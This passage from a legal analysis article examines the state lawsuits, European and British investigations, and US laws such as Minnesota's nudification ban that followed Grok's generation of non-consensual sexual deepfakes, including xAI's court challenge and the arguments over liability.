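Rankin notes that both states rely heavily on investigative journalism. Such reporting is enough to begin a case, but at trial they will need witnesses, their own tests or xAI's internal records. A consumer case lets them demand those records, including any that show what the company knew when it made its public assurances.

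#### The money at stake

Virginia wants $2,500 for each wilful violation, an order against further violations, and the companies' "ill-gotten gains". The total penalty depends almost entirely on how the court counts violations. If each misleading statement is one violation, ten statements would cost the companies $25,000. If each Virginian who read a statement counts separately, two million readers would bring the total to $5 billion. Blair and Lewis (2026), in *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes*, report the state's allegation that the companies misled millions of Virginians, which suggests that the state prefers the second method. Courts have some freedom in setting such penalties and would probably avoid both extremes.

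Oregon is claiming more than $1 million but doesn't give a total. It also wants a permanent injunction, repayment of profits, legal fees and a jury trial.

#### xAI's response

xAI blamed users. In a statement that Silverman quotes, it said that the people who tried to make such images had knowingly broken its terms of service while "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards", and that it had acted promptly to tighten its protections. It called for their prosecution "to the fullest extent of the law".

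This doesn't really answer a deception claim, because the truth of xAI's statements about its safeguards mattered more the worse Grok's users behaved. The promptness is also disputed, since Canada's regulator found that the main technical measures took more than ten days.

xAI added that it had designed these protections to turn down every request for explicit pictures of children or real people. This is another statement to consumers about how Grok works, and the states can test it. The word "designed" gives xAI some protection, because a system can fail at what its makers designed it to do.

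### Paris, Brussels and the British regulators

In January 2026, Paris prosecutors extended an existing investigation of X to Grok's sexual deepfakes. Police searched X's Paris office on 3 February, and the prosecutors summoned Musk and Yaccarino to voluntary interviews in April. The suspected offences included complicity in possessing and distributing CSAM. Under French law, complicity means knowingly helping someone else commit an offence, so the prosecutors can assume that users were guilty and still investigate what the company knew. French investigations of this size usually take years, and no trial had begun by early December.

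The European Commission opened a formal case against X on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The Commission set out to determine whether X had done this before offering Grok's features to Europeans. X has this duty even when a user has plainly committed a crime. If the Commission finds against X, it could fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Ireland's data protection regulator opened a separate inquiry into X in February.

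In Britain, the communications regulator Ofcom opened an investigation of X on 12 January under the Online Safety Act. The following month it said it could not investigate the separate Grok service for creating illegal images, because of how the Act treats chatbots. Ofcom could therefore pursue X as a host but not xAI as the maker of the tool. Data protection law covers both roles, and in February the Information Commissioner's Office opened investigations into X's European company and xAI, partly to find out whether they had built adequate safeguards into Grok. Its conclusions could help Asato, who also relies on data protection law.

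### Minnesota's ban

Minnesota's legislature passed a new law rather than wait for courts to apply older ones. House File 1606, which took effect on 1 August 2026, bans technology that adds a realistic "intimate part" to a picture of an identifiable person when the original didn't show one. According to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026), the state can fine technology companies that let people make such images, and the law does not target the user who asks for the picture.

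The maximum penalty is $500,000 for each "access, download, or use". xAI complains that the law imposes strict liability, with no safe harbour for companies that take reasonable care. If 10,000 people in Minnesota each asked Grok for a forbidden picture and its filters blocked 99.9% of the requests, the ten pictures that got through could cost xAI $5 million. Under negligence law, a jury might well decide that a company with such good filters had taken reasonable care.

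#### xAI's challenge

xAI sued Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, on 27 July and asked two days later for an emergency order. It told the court that the law left it "no practical choice" but to restrict Grok's image editing. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) pointed out that the law then took effect without any announcement of such restrictions, though xAI may have made changes quietly.

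xAI's fear of the law sits awkwardly with its statement in November that Grok should refuse all explicit images of real people. If the refusals always worked, the ban would cost xAI little. The company can reasonably say that no filter is perfect and that the penalty for a rare failure is enormous. But this also concedes that Grok will sometimes undress people, however many users xAI bans.

Judge Donovan Frank refused the emergency order on 31 July because xAI had waited nearly three months after the law was signed, which suggested that the harm was not immediate. The two sides then argued over a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended the law for the length of the case. Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026) reported that the Justice Department filed a statement largely supporting xAI's free speech arguments and citing President Trump's executive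 order against state AI regulation. Such a statement gives the federal government's view but doesn't bind the judge, and an executive order can't repeal a state law by itself.

On 4 September Frank refused the injunction too. Besides the delay, he found no irreparable harm, because a court could deal with any damage to xAI's business later if the law proved unconstitutional. He also thought the public interest strongly favoured Minnesota, which had acted "democratically and nearly unanimously" against an "undisputed harm". Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* quotes him as saying he reached this view "without hesitation".

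He did not say whether xAI was likely to win. This omission was the weak point of the ruling, because judges usually treat even a short loss of free speech as irreparable harm, and normally grant an injunction if the party seeking it is likely to win on the constitutional question. But one might expect a company that thinks it is losing an important freedom to sue sooner.

xAI appealed the same day, according to AI Challenge Watch, and KFIL Radio's *AI Company Fails in Challenge to Minnesota 'Nudification' Law* also reported an appeal on First Amendment grounds. On 2 October the federal appeals court in St. Louis put the ban on hold while the case continues. Minnesota had meanwhile asked Frank to dismiss the suit, and both sides had agreed to postpone that question until he ruled on the injunction. By early December nobody had reported a final decision on whether the law is constitutional.

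#### Whether the law reaches too widely

Mike Masnick of Techdirt, a critic of both Musk and "nudify" apps, thinks the legislature drafted the law badly. It isn't limited to pictures made without consent, so it could cover an adult who edits a photograph of themselves and likes the result, and xAI might owe $500,000 even though the picture harmed nobody.

The legislature had a model for a narrower law in Minnesota's criminal statute against sharing real intimate images without consent. The state's Supreme Court upheld that statute in *State v. Casillas* (2020), even though it accepted that the statute restricted protected speech. The court did so largely because the statute applied only to people who intentionally shared a private sexual image and knew, or should have known, that the person shown had not agreed.

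The American Civil Liberties Union of Minnesota supported an earlier version of the ban in February but opposed the final law after xAI sued. The group said that creating such technology is protected speech but that non-consensual images can do real damage, and that the final law failed to balance the two.

Minnesota answers that the law is narrowly tailored to curb non-consensual sexual imagery, according to Reuters' *Elon Musk's xAI loses Court Bid To Block Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Ban* (2026). It could defend the lack of an exception for consent on the practical ground that a company can't easily tell whether the person in a photograph agreed. A user who wants a fake nude of a classmate will tick a box saying she consented even if she didn't. The law also excludes drawings and other images that nobody would mistake for the person's real body.

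Those are good reasons to regulate the tool, but I don't think they justify penalising a company for a picture that the person in it wanted. The legislature could add an exception for proven consent and a defence for companies with strong safeguards, and the law would keep most of its force.

### User, host or maker

Three other measures divide responsibility differently from Minnesota's law.

| Measure | User | Host | Maker of the tool |
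|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota's ban, on hold since October | No penalty | Liable only if it also offers the tool | Up to $500,000 per use, even if it was careful |
| The EU's ban | Covers professional users, but not private ones | No duty as a host | Must not offer a tool for this purpose, or one without reasonable safeguards |
| US Take It Down Act | Commits a crime by knowingly publishing an image | Must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request | No duty to prevent images |
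| DEFIANCE Act, as the US Senate passed it | Victims can sue | Liable only if it knowingly takes part | No specific duty, though "produced" might cover it |

The EU's ban most resembles Minnesota's. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to add non-consensual sexual deepfakes and CSAM to the practices that the EU's AI Act prohibits. The deal gave companies until 2 December to comply. The ban covers tools that companies sell for making such images and general tools that lack reasonable safeguards against them. Grok would most likely fall into the second group.

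The word "reasonable" gives a careful company a defence that Minnesota does not allow, and the ban covers only people who did not consent. The AI Act still allows fines for prohibited practices of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Someone who uses AI at home to undress a classmate in a photo is generally outside the Act, because it doesn't regulate personal, non-professional use. National criminal law has to deal with such cases.

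The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish non-consensual intimate images, including realistic fakes. Since 19 May 2026, it has also required platforms that mainly carry users' content to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request and to make reasonable efforts to remove copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this requirement. X clearly has to comply, but Grok's separate app may not have to, since it isn't mainly a place where users publish things to one another.

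The Act would do little for many of the people whose pictures Grok altered that winter. Jane Doe, who began the class action in California, waited until the third day for X to remove a picture of her in a bikini. The Act sets a 48-hour deadline for removal, but it covers nudity and sexually explicit conduct, so her picture probably wouldn't qualify. It also applies only once an image has been published, so it does nothing to stop Grok from making one. When @grok posts a picture, a prosecutor could try to treat xAI as the publisher, but would have to prove that the company acted knowingly.

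The DEFIANCE Act would give victims of sexual deepfakes the right to sue in federal court. The Senate passed it without opposition on 13 January 2026, during the controversy over Grok, and sent it to the House of Representatives. A victim could claim a fixed $150,000, or $250,000 if the image was connected to a sexual assault, stalking or harassment. The obvious defendants are people who make such an image to share it, or who knowingly share it.

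The bill doesn't mention the companies behind image generators. A victim could still argue that xAI "produced" the image and disclosed it through @grok. She would need to show that xAI acted knowingly, but on consent, she would only need to show that it recklessly disregarded whether she had agreed. By early January, xAI had already told users that making illegal images would have consequences. For images from that period, recklessness would therefore be considerably easier to prove than knowledge of a particular image, which the criminal statutes behind Masha's Law seem to require.
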